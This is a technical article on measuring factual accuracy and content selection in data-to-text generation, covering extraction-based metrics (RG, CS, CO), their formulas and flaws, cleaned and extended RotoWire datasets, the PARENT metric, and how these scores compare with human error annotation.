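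The German extraction ensemble was probably weaker than the English one. In one part of the competition, teams could use both the tables and the human English report to produce a German report, but they all ignored the tables and translated the English. About 81 percent of the records extracted from each of the four German outputs matched the tables, although the BLEU scores ranged from 36 to 48. Two of the same teams reached 91 and 94 percent when translating into English. Four systems of such different quality are unlikely to have mistranslated the same share of the facts, so it is more likely that the extractor misread a good deal of German, especially as only 242 of the translated reports were for training, compared with 3,398 in the English corpus.

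Baseball required changes to the records themselves. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata (2019), in *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling*, collected reports on about 26,300 games, with 53 record types. The tables of player and team statistics have the same format as in basketball and caused no particular difficulty. But the data also include a play-by-play table, which lists the main events of the game in order, and reports often describe these events without a number. For example, "Ryan O'Hearn homered" contains a player and an event but no value. Puduppully and colleagues gave such events a dummy value of −1, so that the extractor could classify the pair (Ryan O'Hearn, −1) as a home run by a batter.

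Puduppully and colleagues found no reliable way to match innings (the nine rounds of a baseball game) or the running score to words in the text, so the extractor gets nothing from a phrase such as "tied 1–1 in the fourth". Its precision was 83.4 percent and its recall 66.7 percent. They called accurate extraction for baseball a research challenge in itself, and expected the low recall to hurt a competing generator that learned what to write about from the extracted facts.

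*Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021), a later paper on the same two sports, used a retrained baseball extractor. It also solved part of the innings problem, though for matching human reports to the play-by-play table and not for scoring. Its program gives GPT-2, an early large language model, the text up to a word like "fourth". If "inning" is among the model's ten most likely next words, the program labels the word as a reference to an inning. On held-out data, this had 98 percent precision and 98 percent recall.

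Other researchers have moved away from automatic labels. Sarangian (2023), in *Large Data-to-Text Generation*, trained a language model to write out the facts in a basketball report, using a small set of human annotations that he expanded automatically. The model covers three times as many types of fact as earlier extractors, with higher precision and recall. *Tree-of-Text* (2026) uses a large language model that extracts the facts after seeing a few examples. It scored over 70 percent on every measure against manual annotations. Most of the older networks' scores are higher, but they were measured against labels from automatic matching, which is a less strict test.

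## How extracted facts become scores

The extractor turns each report into a list of records. Wiseman and colleagues defined three scores that use these lists to compare systems. Relation generation (RG) compares the records from the generated text with the data. Content selection (CS) compares them with the records that the same extractor finds in the reference text. Content ordering (CO) compares the order of the records in the generated and reference texts.

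### The formulas

Let $s$ be the records in the data, $G$ the records from the generated text, and $H$ the records from the human-written reference. $G$ and $H$ are sets, so a record counts once however often the text repeats it. RG precision is the share of the generated text's records that are in the data:

$$\text{RG precision} = \frac{|G \cap s|}{|G|}$$

RG also includes the average number of records per report, because a text can have high precision while stating only two facts.

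CS has a precision and a recall, both measured against the reference:

$$\text{CS precision} = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{CS recall} = \frac{|G \cap H|}{|H|}$$

Some papers also give F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is low if either of them is low.

For CO, let $g$ and $h$ be the two lists of records in the order in which the texts state them. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance $d(g,h)$ is the smallest number of edits that turns one list into the other. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a record, or swaps two neighbours. CO divides this distance by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1:

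$$\text{CO} = 1 - \frac{d(g,h)}{\max(|g|,|h|)}$$

Wiseman and colleagues chose Damerau-Levenshtein distance because two reports rarely state the same facts, and Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, works only if both lists contain the same items. Results tables often label the CO column "DLD" after this distance, although a higher figure means a closer match.

### A worked example

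Suppose that a generated report on the Atlanta–Miami game yields five records, and the reference yields four.

| Position | Generated text | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dwight Howard, points, 23 | Tyler Johnson, points, 27 |
| 2 | Dwight Howard, rebounds, 17 | Dwight Howard, points, 23 |
| 3 | Tyler Johnson, points, 27 | Dwight Howard, rebounds, 17 |
| 4 | Tyler Johnson, assists, 4 | Paul Millsap, rebounds, 9 |
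| 5 | Paul Millsap, points, 21 | |

The generated text gives Johnson 4 assists, but the box score lists 5. The other four generated records match the data, so RG precision is 4/5, or 80 percent. Three of the five generated records are also in the reference, which gives a CS precision of 3/5, or 60 percent. The reference has four records, so CS recall is 3/4, or 75 percent.

Turning the generated list into the reference list takes four edits: inserting Johnson's points at the front, deleting them from their old place, replacing Johnson's assists with Millsap's rebounds, and deleting Millsap's points. The longer list has five records, so CO is 1 − 4/5, or 20 percent.

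Millsap's 21 points are true, but they lower CS precision exactly as much as Johnson's false assists do, because CS compares the facts extracted from the system's text with those extracted from the sportswriter's, not with the data. If the sportswriter had made the same mistake about the assists, the system's CS scores would have been higher.

CO also depends on which facts the texts contain, as well as their order. Only Johnson's points are out of order, and moving them to the front would raise CO from 20 to 60 percent. Raising it further would require changing the content, because each record in the longer list with no counterpart in the other list requires at least one edit. If neither text repeats a record, CO therefore cannot exceed the lower of CS precision and CS recall. A low CO may mean that a system chose different facts from the writer, even if it arranged its own facts sensibly.

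### The first results

Wiseman and colleagues scored their systems on the development data, the reports they had set aside for tuning. The neural systems in this table used beam search, which kept five partial texts at each step. All figures except the count are percentages.

| System | RG precision | RG count | CS precision | CS recall | CO | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports | 91.77 | 12.84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
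| Template | 99.35 | 49.70 | 18.28 | 65.52 | 12.20 | 6.87 |
| Joint copy | 47.00 | 10.67 | 16.52 | 26.08 | 7.28 | 10.23 |
| Joint copy with reconstruction | 62.11 | 10.90 | 21.36 | 26.26 | 9.07 | 10.85 |
| Conditional copy | 71.07 | 12.61 | 21.90 | 27.27 | 8.70 | 14.46 |

The human reports score 100 on CS, CO and BLEU because the comparison is with themselves.

RG precision reverses BLEU's low ranking of the template and also separates neural systems that older measures score similarly. Adding the reconstruction loss to the joint copy model raised RG precision by 15 points and BLEU by less than one. Perplexity was between 7.2 and 7.5 for every neural model, while RG precision ranged from 47 to 71 percent, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have missed most of the difference in accuracy.

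The template puts 54 figures in every report. Its opening sentence contains six, and each of its six player sentences contains eight, six of them about shots. The 54 figures include about two thirds of the facts that the extractor finds in the human version, but a sportswriter would leave out most of the 54, so CS precision is only 18 percent.

Beam search improved some of the conditional copy model's scores and lowered others. When the search kept one partial text at a time instead of five, the model produced 9.09 records per report, with a CS precision of 25.15 percent and a CO of 9.00 percent. The wider search added records, including many that the human writers had not chosen. Wiseman and colleagues suggested that the extra records might also explain the lower CO.

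"Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation" found no correlation between BLEU and either content selection (CS) or content ordering (CO), and took the template's higher CO on the validation data as a sign that neural systems needed better ways to order content. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because on the test data the template's CO was 8.04 percent, slightly below the conditional copy model's 8.68, although the template's other scores hardly changed.

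### Does the count include wrong records?

Papers define the RG count in two ways. Wiseman and colleagues, like Puduppully and colleagues, count only the extracted records that also appear in the data. Iso and colleagues describe the count as the average number of extracted records, right or wrong, and Wang gives a formula with the same meaning. In the worked example, the count is 4 by the first definition and 5 by the second.

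The difference is large for an inaccurate system. If the joint copy model's count of 10.67 includes only correct records, then at 47 percent precision its reports contained about 23 extractable facts, 12 of them wrong. If the count includes all extracted records, they contained about 11, with between 5 and 6 wrong.

The CS scores indicate that the RG count includes only correct records. CS precision and recall have the same numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives the number of records in the generated reports relative to the human ones. For the joint copy model this ratio is 26.08/16.52, or about 1.58, yet the model's RG count is lower than the human count of 12.84. Dividing each count by its RG precision, to add back the incorrect records, gives 22.7 records for the model and 14.0 for the human reports, a ratio of 1.62, which is close to 1.58.

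The figures that Iso and colleagues published pass the same test, although they define the count differently. For their retrained version of the 2017 model, the CS scores imply 1.29 times as many records as in the human reports. The published counts give a ratio of 1.30 if they cover only correct records, and 0.84 if they cover all records. The papers therefore seem to report the same quantity, the number of correct records.

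### Why human reports fall short of 100 percent

Extraction errors cause some of the failed lookups in human reports, but others occur because the report disagrees with its table. Even with the swapped team names in the Atlanta–Miami table corrected, the report gives Miami 34 rebounds and 42 percent shooting, while the table has 33 and 43.

Neither figure is necessarily the writer's mistake. When Iso and colleagues downloaded the box scores again in 2019, some differed from those in the original corpus. A sportswriter who finishes soon after the game may be using statistics that are later revised.

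A generator that copies from the table the checker uses can score above 91.77 percent without being more truthful than a sportswriter. The template scored above that figure from the start, and several neural systems have since.

### From 71 percent to above 90

Later systems raised RG precision mainly by limiting which records the decoder could draw on at each point. Puduppully, Dong and Lapata first built a two-stage planning model. One network picks records from the table one after another to form an ordered plan. A second network writes the report from the plan alone, so its input is a few dozen records instead of more than 600.

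Their entity model, also from 2019, has no separate plan. It keeps a vector for each player and team and updates these vectors as it writes. At each step, attention first weighs the players and teams, then the records within each. This is meant to make a sentence about one player less likely to contain another player's number.

Puduppully and colleagues published test scores for both systems alongside the older ones. Wang later rescored the entity model after correcting the scoring script.

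| System | RG precision | RG count | CS precision | CS recall | CO | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.94 | 54.23 | 26.99 | 58.16 | 14.92 | 8.46 |
| Conditional copy (2017) | 74.80 | 23.72 | 29.49 | 36.18 | 15.42 | 14.19 |
| Planning model | 87.47 | 34.28 | 34.18 | 51.22 | 18.58 | 16.50 |
| Entity model | 92.69 | 30.11 | 38.64 | 48.51 | 20.17 | 16.12 |
| Entity model, Wang's rescoring | 91.87 | 21.53 | 42.61 | 38.31 | 19.50 | 16.12 |

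Iso and colleagues made the choice of record an explicit step. At each word, their tracking model determines whether to use a new record. If so, it selects a player or team, then a statistic, and copies the value into the text. It also keeps track of which records it has used. The model's RG precision was 94.4 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for the human reports.

That result comes from their smaller version of the corpus, without repeated games. Older systems did worse on this version, with the planning model reaching only 83.17 percent and the 2017 model 60.14. Iso and colleagues suspected that the planning model needed more training data than their corpus contained.

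By 2021 the macro planning system had reached about 97.6 percent on basketball. Wang also removed facts that weren't in the tables from the training reports, which raised existing models' scores by a few points.

### A bug in the scoring script

Some differences between papers come from the scoring rather than the systems. The 2017 conditional copy model had 12.82 correct records per report in its original test and 23.72 in the table above, and its CO rose from 8.68 to 15.42 percent, while its BLEU score barely changed. Puduppully and colleagues used an updated extractor, which finds more of the facts in any report. An increase of that size would look like a major advance to someone who compared a new system with the 2017 figures.

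Wang rescored the entity model for a different reason. He reports that he had fixed a bug in the evaluation script and that one of the original paper's authors had endorsed the fix. The BLEU score is the same in both papers, so the generated reports were presumably the same. Correcting the script reduced the entity model's count from 30.11 to 21.53, which is below the count for the 2017 model. CS recall fell by ten points and CS precision rose by four, but RG precision changed by less than one point.

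The correction reverses one of the rankings. Wang's figures lower the entity model's CS F1 from the published 43.0 percent to 40.3, which puts it below the planning model's 41.0. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Wang's scores for the planning model and the 2017 model are identical to the earlier ones. Either the bug did not affect those scores or he did not rescore the two models.

A paper that takes its baselines from earlier publications may therefore be comparing scores computed by two different scripts. RG precision seems fairly robust to this difference, but the RG count and the CS scores are not.

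A later rewrite of the software gives similar evidence. The original combined Python 2 with Lua, a language that few research groups still use. *Pytorch Code for the RG metric of Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* converts it to newer tools with as few changes as possible. Its developers ran both versions on the macro planning system's reports. RG precision was 97.6 percent with the old code and 97.7 percent with the new, but the count dropped from 42.1 to 39.2.

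Part of the difference may come from retraining. The extractor's six networks start from random values, so two laboratories that train their own will get slightly different ones. Training occasionally fails and produces a network that labels almost every pair as unrelated. Its measured accuracy can then be close to 100 percent, because it identifies so few relations that could be wrong, but its recall is near zero.

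Like the old code, the new code can mistake "The San Antonio Spurs" for two teams, "San Antonio Spurs" and "Spurs", so a single statement about the team may produce two records. This might explain why Iso and colleagues report a count of 54.63 for the template, which has 54 figures per report. A user who suspects such a problem can make the program print every record, marked right or wrong.

### Higher scores without better reports

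A system can raise its RG precision by leaving out facts it is likely to get wrong. In the baseball tests by Puduppully and colleagues, the conditional copy model had an RG precision of 92.19 percent, compared with 88.29 for the entity model. When the researchers read the reports, they found that the copy model tended to write about one or two players and get most of the facts about them right. The entity model covered more of the game but sometimes attached a fact to the wrong player. The copy model's narrower coverage is reflected in its CS recall, which was 50 percent, compared with 61 for the entity model.

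The same trade-off appeared within the entity model. On the baseball development data, a version whose vectors stayed fixed during writing had an RG precision of 93.71 percent. Letting the vectors change reduced this to 88.16 percent but raised CS recall from 52 to 62 percent. A developer who optimised RG precision alone would have kept the vectors fixed and produced less complete reports.

A model can also gain precision by writing every report to the same pattern. Wang trained the entity model on his cleaned reports and examined the results because its CS and CO scores had changed so much. In 97.8 percent of cases, the model gave the score of the game and then stated that one of the teams "were the superior shooters". Its original reports showed a similar but weaker pattern. RG precision still rose from 91.87 to 93.09 percent with the new training. CS precision fell from 43 to 32 percent,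 so someone who looked at all the scores could have noticed that something was wrong.

Repetition does not lower RG scores, because a repeated record counts once. Puduppully and colleagues print a report by the planning model that introduces Donatas Motiejunas as the leading scorer with 25 points, and later repeats that he came off the bench and scored 25. Iso and colleagues found such duplicates in 15.8 percent of the planning model's reports and 36.0 percent of the 2017 model's. Their own system, which keeps a memory of used records, produced duplicates in only 4.2 percent, an improvement for readers that RG does not measure.

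A high RG precision also doesn't mean that the sentences around the numbers make sense. Iso and colleagues print a report that their tracking model generated for a game Milwaukee won 105–104 in New York. It says that Giannis Antetokounmpo led the Knicks with a game-high 27 points. The record (Giannis Antetokounmpo, points, 27) matches the table, but he was playing for Milwaukee, and Carmelo Anthony of the Knicks scored 30. The report also mentions "a 25-foot lead" and ends by discussing Cleveland's place in the standings, although Cleveland was not playing.

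CS and CO can rise for reasons that have little to do with quality, because each game usually has only one reference. Iso and colleagues gave their model an input identifying which of 32 writers had written each reference. With this input, CS F1 rose from 42.40 to 54.58 percent and CO from 19.38 to 25.75, while RG precision fell from 94.38 to 92.00. The model became better at predicting what a particular writer would mention. That may be useful to a publisher who wants a consistent style, but another writer's selection could have served readers just as well.

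Wang thought it unrealistic to expect a model to imitate every writer's choices, and suggested comparing each generated report with several references. Sports suit this idea because many outlets cover the same game, and the teams and date are enough to match their reports. A fact that most writers mention is probably important, but one that only one writer mentions may be a matter of taste.

### How widely researchers use the scores

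The three scores became standard for RotoWire but spread little beyond it. Osuji and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on data-to-text generation from 2017 to 2022 and found RG, CS and CO in 11 of them. Ten of those 11 used RotoWire or a revised version of it, and the other used short texts, including Wikipedia biographies. BLEU appeared in 80 of the 90 papers, and METEOR, which also compares words with a reference, appeared in 40.

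The work needed to set up RG is a likely reason. RG needs new record types and a new extractor for each subject, even for another sport, while BLEU works on any subject with only a reference and a few lines of code. In addition, many other corpora pair a few facts with one or two sentences, so there is less to select and order.

The organisers of the 2019 shared task used the scores to compare systems that write basketball reports. Thomson and colleagues relied on them to conclude that a neural system writes better reports when carefully chosen information is added to its tables. Their study had no other automatic measure of anything beyond fluency, and its conclusion is only as reliable as the scores' agreement with the judgement of a person reading the report.

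## Reference texts that state facts missing from the data

CS, CO and BLEU all use the sportswriter's report as a model of what a system should write from the tables. But Wang found that about 40 percent of the content of the RotoWire reports matches no record. To see what this content was, he read 30 reports, counted 157 statistical statements (about five per report) that he could not trace to the tables, and sorted them into five types.

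| Type | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| History | 43.9% | A player's average over recent games, or a career high |
| Schedule | 21.0% | A team's next opponent |
| Events during the game | 14.7% | A winning shot with one second left |
| Inference | 14.7% | A claim that one player carried his team to victory |
| Aggregation | 5.7% | The combined score of two stars |

Most of these statements are probably true. One report on a Houston win over Denver says that Dwight Howard had missed eleven games with a knee injury and was supposed to play only 24 minutes, but played 30. The box score includes only the 30 minutes. For a reader who has Howard on a fantasy team, the injury may be the most useful fact in the report.

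A program could calculate some of these types of facts from the tables. Two players' combined score, for example, is the sum of two records. But last week's results and next week's opponent can't be calculated from a single box score, and history and schedule make up about 65 percent of the total. The same statements cause trouble in the opposite task, turning reports into tables. *Map&Make* (2025), a system for that task, needs an explicit instruction to keep only the figures from the game in question.

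### How the gap affects training and scores

To find common facts that the tables lack, Thomson and colleagues replaced the names in the reports with placeholders and counted the resulting sentence patterns. The most common kind of opening sentence gives the two teams, the score and the day of the week. More than 800 sentences in the training reports have roughly this form, but the tables do not contain the day.

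A model trained on hundreds of openings that end in "on Wednesday" or "on Friday" learns to put a weekday there. Its input doesn't include the date, so nothing in the data determines which weekday it generates.

The usual scores do little to discourage guessing a weekday that the data doesn't give. BLEU may reward the guess, because it will sometimes match the weekday in the reference. RG ignores it, because the extractor finds no record in it. A system that leaves out the weekday can lose BLEU points and gains nothing in RG precision. Wang argued that such misleading results kept better systems from standing out.

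The problem also occurs outside sports. In their survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) name mismatches between sources and references as one of the main causes of unsupported statements. They compare two collections of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DM. In XSum, the reference summary is the article's own introductory sentence, which often contains details missing from the rest of the article. An earlier study found unsupported content in 76.9 percent of these references. The CNN/DM references have much less of it. Human annotators found unsupported content in 66.7 percent of the neural model BART's summaries for XSum and 24.7 percent of its summaries for CNN/DM. The collections also differ in other ways, such as summary length, so the references may not explain the whole gap.

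### Removing the ungrounded sentences

Wang cut the unsupported content. He first added about 2,600 newer games to RotoWire, for a total of about 7,500. Then he used his extraction rules to find the numbers in each report that matched the tables. He kept a run of sentences about one player or team only if at least one number in it matched. He called the result RotoWire-FG, for "fact grounding".

Wang cut the average report from 334 words to 206. The number of records it mentioned rose slightly, from 27.2 to 28.5, because he had also added team statistics to the tables. Almost nothing in the 38 percent of the text that he removed could therefore have been confirmed against the tables.

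The rule keeps or drops whole runs of sentences, so it can keep an unsupported statement next to a supported one. *SportSett:Basketball* (Thomson, Reiter and Sripada, 2020) quotes a sentence from RotoWire-FG about Anthony Davis averaging 27 points over his last four games, which cannot be confirmed from the box score for one game.

To isolate the effect of cleaning, Wang retrained three existing models on trimmed versions of the original training reports and changed nothing else. He tested them against the original, untrimmed references. The last column of the table below is calculated from his figures and leaves out BLEU's penalty for short texts.

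| Model | RG precision | BLEU | BLEU without the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional copy (2017) | 74.80 → 79.88 | 14.19 → 8.68 | 14.2 → 14.4 |
| Planning model | 87.47 → 91.46 | 16.50 → 10.25 | 17.3 → 19.2 |
| Entity model | 91.87 → 93.09 | 16.12 → 10.17 | 19.3 → 17.8 |

RG precision rose for all three models. According to Wang, unsupported numbers in the training reports had made it harder for the models to learn when to copy a value from the table.

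BLEU fell by more than a third, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the cleaner training data. The drop came mainly from BLEU's penalty for short output, because the models had learned to write shorter reports. The size of the penalty implies that their reports were 61 to 67 percent as long as the references. Without it, the planning model's score would have risen and the copy model's would have barely changed. Only the entity model, whose reports had all come to follow a single pattern, would have scored worse.

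A BLEU score of 8 or 9 is very low for this corpus. Thomson, Reiter and Sripada compared human reports with reports on other games played by the same home team and got a BLEU score of 8.0. So a report about the wrong game can score nearly as well as the retrained copy model, although the two scores come from different test games.

RG misses most invented claims, so the rise in RG precision does not show how many the cleaning prevented. Wang later read the summaries that two planning models trained on RotoWire-FG generated for 30 games, and found that about 3 percent of the sentences were still ungrounded. He gives no figure for models trained on the original reports.

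In RotoWire-FG, the references are trimmed too, so short reports no longer lose points. The planning model scored 23.86 BLEU on this dataset. Wang improved the model by adding a training task in which it had to put each number in a report back into the right cell of an empty table. This raised RG precision from 94.21 to 95.70 percent.

Trimming the reference texts also changes the task. Thomson and colleagues, who think the aim is to do the sportswriter's whole job, object that models trained on RotoWire-FG no longer produce some of the most common sentences in human reports, such as those about each team's next opponent.

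### Adding the missing data

The alternative is to keep the reports and extend the tables. Thomson, Reiter and Sripada built SportSett:Basketball, a database that covers every regular-season game in five NBA seasons. It includes dates and stadiums, and links each game to the teams' previous and next games.

In the later study, Thomson and colleagues trained the same neural system ten times with some of this information and ten times without it. They added the day and place of the game and of each team's next game. This raised average RG precision from 70 or 71 percent to between 75 and 77 percent, depending on which score they used to decide when to stop training. BLEU did not change significantly.

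Part of the gain may come from the weekdays, since the extended extractor recognises them and can penalise a system that has to guess them. If so, the gain means that RG can count invented facts of this kind once both the tables and the extractor cover them, not that the system became better at reporting points and rebounds.

*Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation* (Lapalme, 2023) describes a rule-based program that uses the database. Its report on Miami's win in Philadelphia in November 2014 correctly says that Miami will play Toronto next and Philadelphia will play Houston. But supplying the right data does not prevent every error. The same report credits Philadelphia's Tony Wroten with a game-high 21 points, although Miami's Chris Bosh scored 30.

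Thomson and colleagues considered it impractical to store every fact like "in three of his last five games", because such phrases can combine any statistic with any number of games. Other facts come from outside the statistics. The *sportsett_basketball* page in GEM, a collection of text generation benchmarks, shows the full data for the same Miami game along with a human report. According to the report, Miami's Josh McRoberts was returning from toe surgery and Philadelphia's Michael Carter-Williams would be out until 13 November. The data include the next games but no injuries.

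### Games in both training and test data

SportSett also addresses the overlap between RotoWire's training and test games. Thomson, Reiter and Sripada found that RotoWire-FG had almost the same amount of overlap as the original corpus. They recommend splitting the data by season, with 2014 to 2016 for training, 2017 for tuning and 2018 for testing. This resembles real use, where a system learns from past seasons and writes about new games.

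Thomson, Reiter and Sripada tested the effect of the overlap by training one system ten times on each of three splits: the random split of RotoWire-FG, the same split with the overlap removed, and the season split. BLEU scores did not differ significantly between the first two. Scores on the season split were significantly higher, but its test games were different, so the researchers drew no conclusion from that.

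The overlap therefore seems to have had little effect on published BLEU scores, probably because the two reports on a repeated game usually had different authors. A model that memorised one report would still produce text that differed from the other.

The experiment did not measure RG, which the overlap could affect more. A model trained on a game's table and a correct report of that game might copy the right values more easily. Older systems scored lower on the corpus that Iso and colleagues built without repeated games, but that corpus also has a fifth fewer training reports. Published RG scores may therefore be somewhat too high. Rankings are probably more reliable, because the overlap was the same for all systems tested on the same split.

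A season split leaves a little overlap, as GEM points out, because a career total in a 2018 report includes points from earlier seasons. Random splits are still in use. *Tree-of-Text* tested its method in 2026 on RotoWire-FG with 5,340 games for training, 1,147 for tuning and 1,148 for testing. The overlap matters less there because the method prompts an existing language model, gpt-4o-mini, instead of training a new one. But that model's training data may include the RotoWire reports from the web, and no split of the corpus can rule that out.

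### Checking against both the table and the reference

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) changed the metric instead of rebuilding the corpus in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, because rebuilding a corpus takes a lot of work. They used WikiBio, a corpus of opening sentences from Wikipedia biographies. Human judges found that 62 percent of the references included information the table did not support.

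One reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm. The table lists him as a drummer born in Seattle, Washington, but does not include the band. A generated sentence that falsely puts him in the Grateful Dead has a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that correctly says he was from Seattle, Washington, scores only 0.73. The new metric, PARENT, gives the false sentence 0.76 and the correct one 0.84.

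PARENT compares sequences of one to four words, as BLEU does, but first gives each sequence $g$ a weight $w(g)$ that estimates how well the table supports it. In the simpler of its two versions, $w(g)$ is the share of words in $g$ that occur anywhere in the table. The other version estimates it from how often words in tables and texts occur together in the training data, which helps with paraphrases.

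Let $X_n$ be the sequences of $n$ words in the generated text and $Y_n$ those in the reference. For precision, a sequence earns full credit if it is in the reference. Otherwise its credit is its weight:

$$P_n = \frac{1}{|X_n|} \sum_{g \in X_n} c(g), \qquad c(g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \in Y_n \\ w(g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Recall against the reference uses the same weights, so leaving out unsupported content costs little or nothing:

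$$Q_n = \frac{\sum_{g \in X_n \cap Y_n} w(g)}{\sum_{g \in Y_n} w(g)}$$

PARENT counts repeated sequences as BLEU does. It takes the geometric mean over the four sequence lengths to get a single precision $P$ and reference recall $Q$. It also measures table recall $T$, the average share of each table value that appears in the text. It combines the two recalls as $Q^{1-\lambda}\,T^{\lambda}$, and the final score is the F1 of $P$ and this combined recall. By default, $1-\lambda$ is the share of the table that the reference covers, so a reference that leaves out much of the table has less influence.

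For a short example, suppose the table has only three values: "Michael Dahlquist", "drummer" and "Seattle Washington". The reference is "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The false sentence is "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead", and the true one is "Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle Washington". With single words only, the parts are:

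| | False sentence | True sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8/11 | 7/8 |
| Recall against the reference | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Recall against the table | 2/3 | 3/3 |

"Washington" gets full credit because it is in the table, even though it is not in the reference, while "California", "Grateful" and "Dead" get none. Recall counts only the reference words "Michael", "Dahlquist", "drummer" and "Seattle", so neither sentence loses points for leaving out Silkworm. The reference covers five sixths of the table, so $\lambda$ is 1/6. With all four sequence lengths, PARENT is higher for the true sentence (0.70) than for the false one (0.64), whereas BLEU is higher for the false sentence (0.59) than for the true one (0.42).

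PARENT still gives full precision credit to anything in the reference, even if the data doesn't support it. A system that guesses weekdays will therefore often get credit for them, although Dhingra and colleagues considered this approach safe because a system is very unlikely to produce a word like "Silkworm" by chance.

The simpler version of PARENT also ignores which value belongs to which person. In a box score with hundreds of small numbers, almost any number of rebounds would match some cell, so a sentence that gave Howard a teammate's rebounds could earn full credit. An extraction-based metric would catch the error by comparing the claim with Howard's own record. PARENT is better suited to small tables about one subject, like those in WikiBio.

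### PARENT and extraction against human preferences

Dhingra and colleagues tested the metrics on the output of 16 systems. Crowd workers made 8,800 comparisons between pairs of sentences, covering 1,100 tables. They judged how natural and informative each sentence was, and were told to mark a sentence down for any information that was not in the table, even if it was true. They rated the best type of neural system above the Wikipedia references.

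The comparison included RG and CS, which required a new extractor because WikiBio tables do not share a fixed set of columns. For this, Dhingra and colleagues trained a network to generate a table from a sentence, but its F1 was only 35.1 percent. They also tried a version of RG that includes recall against the input table. The table below shows how closely each metric's scores correlated with human preferences, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

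| Metric | Four types of system | Thirteen settings of one system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| CS | 0.74 | −0.60 | 0.07 |
| RG | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| RG with recall | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| PARENT, simpler version | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

RG did much better than BLEU despite the weak extractor, probably because many of the extractor's errors affected all systems alike and averaged out over 1,100 tables. CS compares the text only with the reference, and among similar systems it tended to give higher scores to the ones people liked less.

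PARENT's lead over RG with recall comes entirely from the first column, which compares only four systems. In the second column, the two metrics are level. Four of the thirteen settings there had used RG's extractor to choose between candidate sentences, so some of the sentences RG scored had been selected with its own extractor. PARENT's clearer advantage is that it needs no trained extractor.

Without the table weights, PARENT's average correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.84 to 0.17. Its advantage over BLEU was much smaller on WebNLG, a corpus in which people wrote the references from the data. There, the version of PARENT that handles paraphrases had an average correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for BLEU.

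All these correlations are for whole systems. For pairs of individual sentences, BLEU matched the human choice of the better sentence 55.6 percent of the time, RG with recall 58.8 percent and the better version of PARENT 60.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

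## How well fact extraction agrees with human checkers

A developer who picks the system with the higher RG precision assumes that its reports contain a smaller share of false statements. When they introduced the metric, Wiseman and colleagues tested this assumption by having people check sentences from the same systems. Later researchers had more careful checkers review whole reports, and extraction did much worse.

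### Counting facts in single sentences

Wiseman and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each rater was shown a game's tables and sentences from reports on the game, and counted how many facts in each sentence the tables supported and how many the tables contradicted. The study covered 20 games, with 20 sentences for each.

The last two columns below follow from the published figures. The share of failed lookups is 100 percent minus RG precision.

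| Source of the sentences | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence | Share contradicted | Failed lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports | 2.04 | 0.70 | 26% | 8% |
| Joint copy | 1.65 | 2.31 | 58% | 52% |
| Joint copy with reconstruction | 2.33 | 1.83 | 44% | 42% |
| The same with the variation penalty | 2.43 | 1.16 | 32% | 39% |
| Conditional copy | 3.05 | 1.48 | 33% | 31% |

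The two measures rank the systems almost identically. Both place joint copy last and the plain reconstruction version second to last. They differ only on the best two neural systems, which the raters scored equally but which were eight points apart in RG precision.

The evidence for this ranking is weak, though. When Wiseman and colleagues tested the counts of contradicted facts for statistical significance, the only pair of neural systems that differed reliably was joint copy with and without both additions. The test compared counts per sentence, which probably hid some of the conditional copy model's advantage, because its sentences contained the most facts. The study therefore supports using RG to tell a bad system from a clearly better one, but it doesn't show whether RG can detect smaller differences.

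The result for human-written reports raises doubts about the raters. They found an average of 0.70 contradicted facts per sentence in reports by professional sportswriters. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, later had screened annotators check 40 RotoWire reports and found 63 errors in 556 sentences, or 0.11 per sentence. Even if every statement the annotators could not check were counted as an error, the rate would be only 0.35.

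The 2017 raters may have marked a fact as contradicted when it wasn't in the tables, such as a team's next opponent. Some of the tables also had the two teams' names swapped, which would make a correct report look wrong. Both problems would affect all the systems to some extent, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

In a second study, raters scored 30 reports from 1 to 7 on how natural the order of facts was. The human-written reports averaged 5.19 and those from the neural systems averaged between 3.90 and 4.43, but no two averages differed significantly. The study therefore gave no real support to CO, the ordering score.

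### Marking every error in a report

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, proposed a stricter procedure. Annotators read a whole report, mark each error, assign it to one of six categories and correct it if they can. They look for statements that are false in the real world, whether or not the system's input included the relevant facts.

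Thomson and Reiter applied this to 21 generated reports averaging 289 words. Seven came from the conditional copy model, seven from the planning model, and seven from a 2020 system by Clément Rebuffel and colleagues, which encodes the statistics of each player or team as a group. Most of the examples below come from a demonstration text about a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns.

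| Category | Errors in 21 reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | The Grizzlies score 59 points in the first half instead of 46 |
| Name | 105 | The game is on Monday instead of Wednesday |
| Word | 80 | The Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in a half that the Suns won |
| Context | 19 | Isaiah Thomas of the Suns "added" 15 points, in a passage about the Grizzlies |
| Not checkable | 6 | A player's scoring average up to that point in the season |
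| Other | 3 | A phrase that makes no sense |
| No majority for any category | 21 | |

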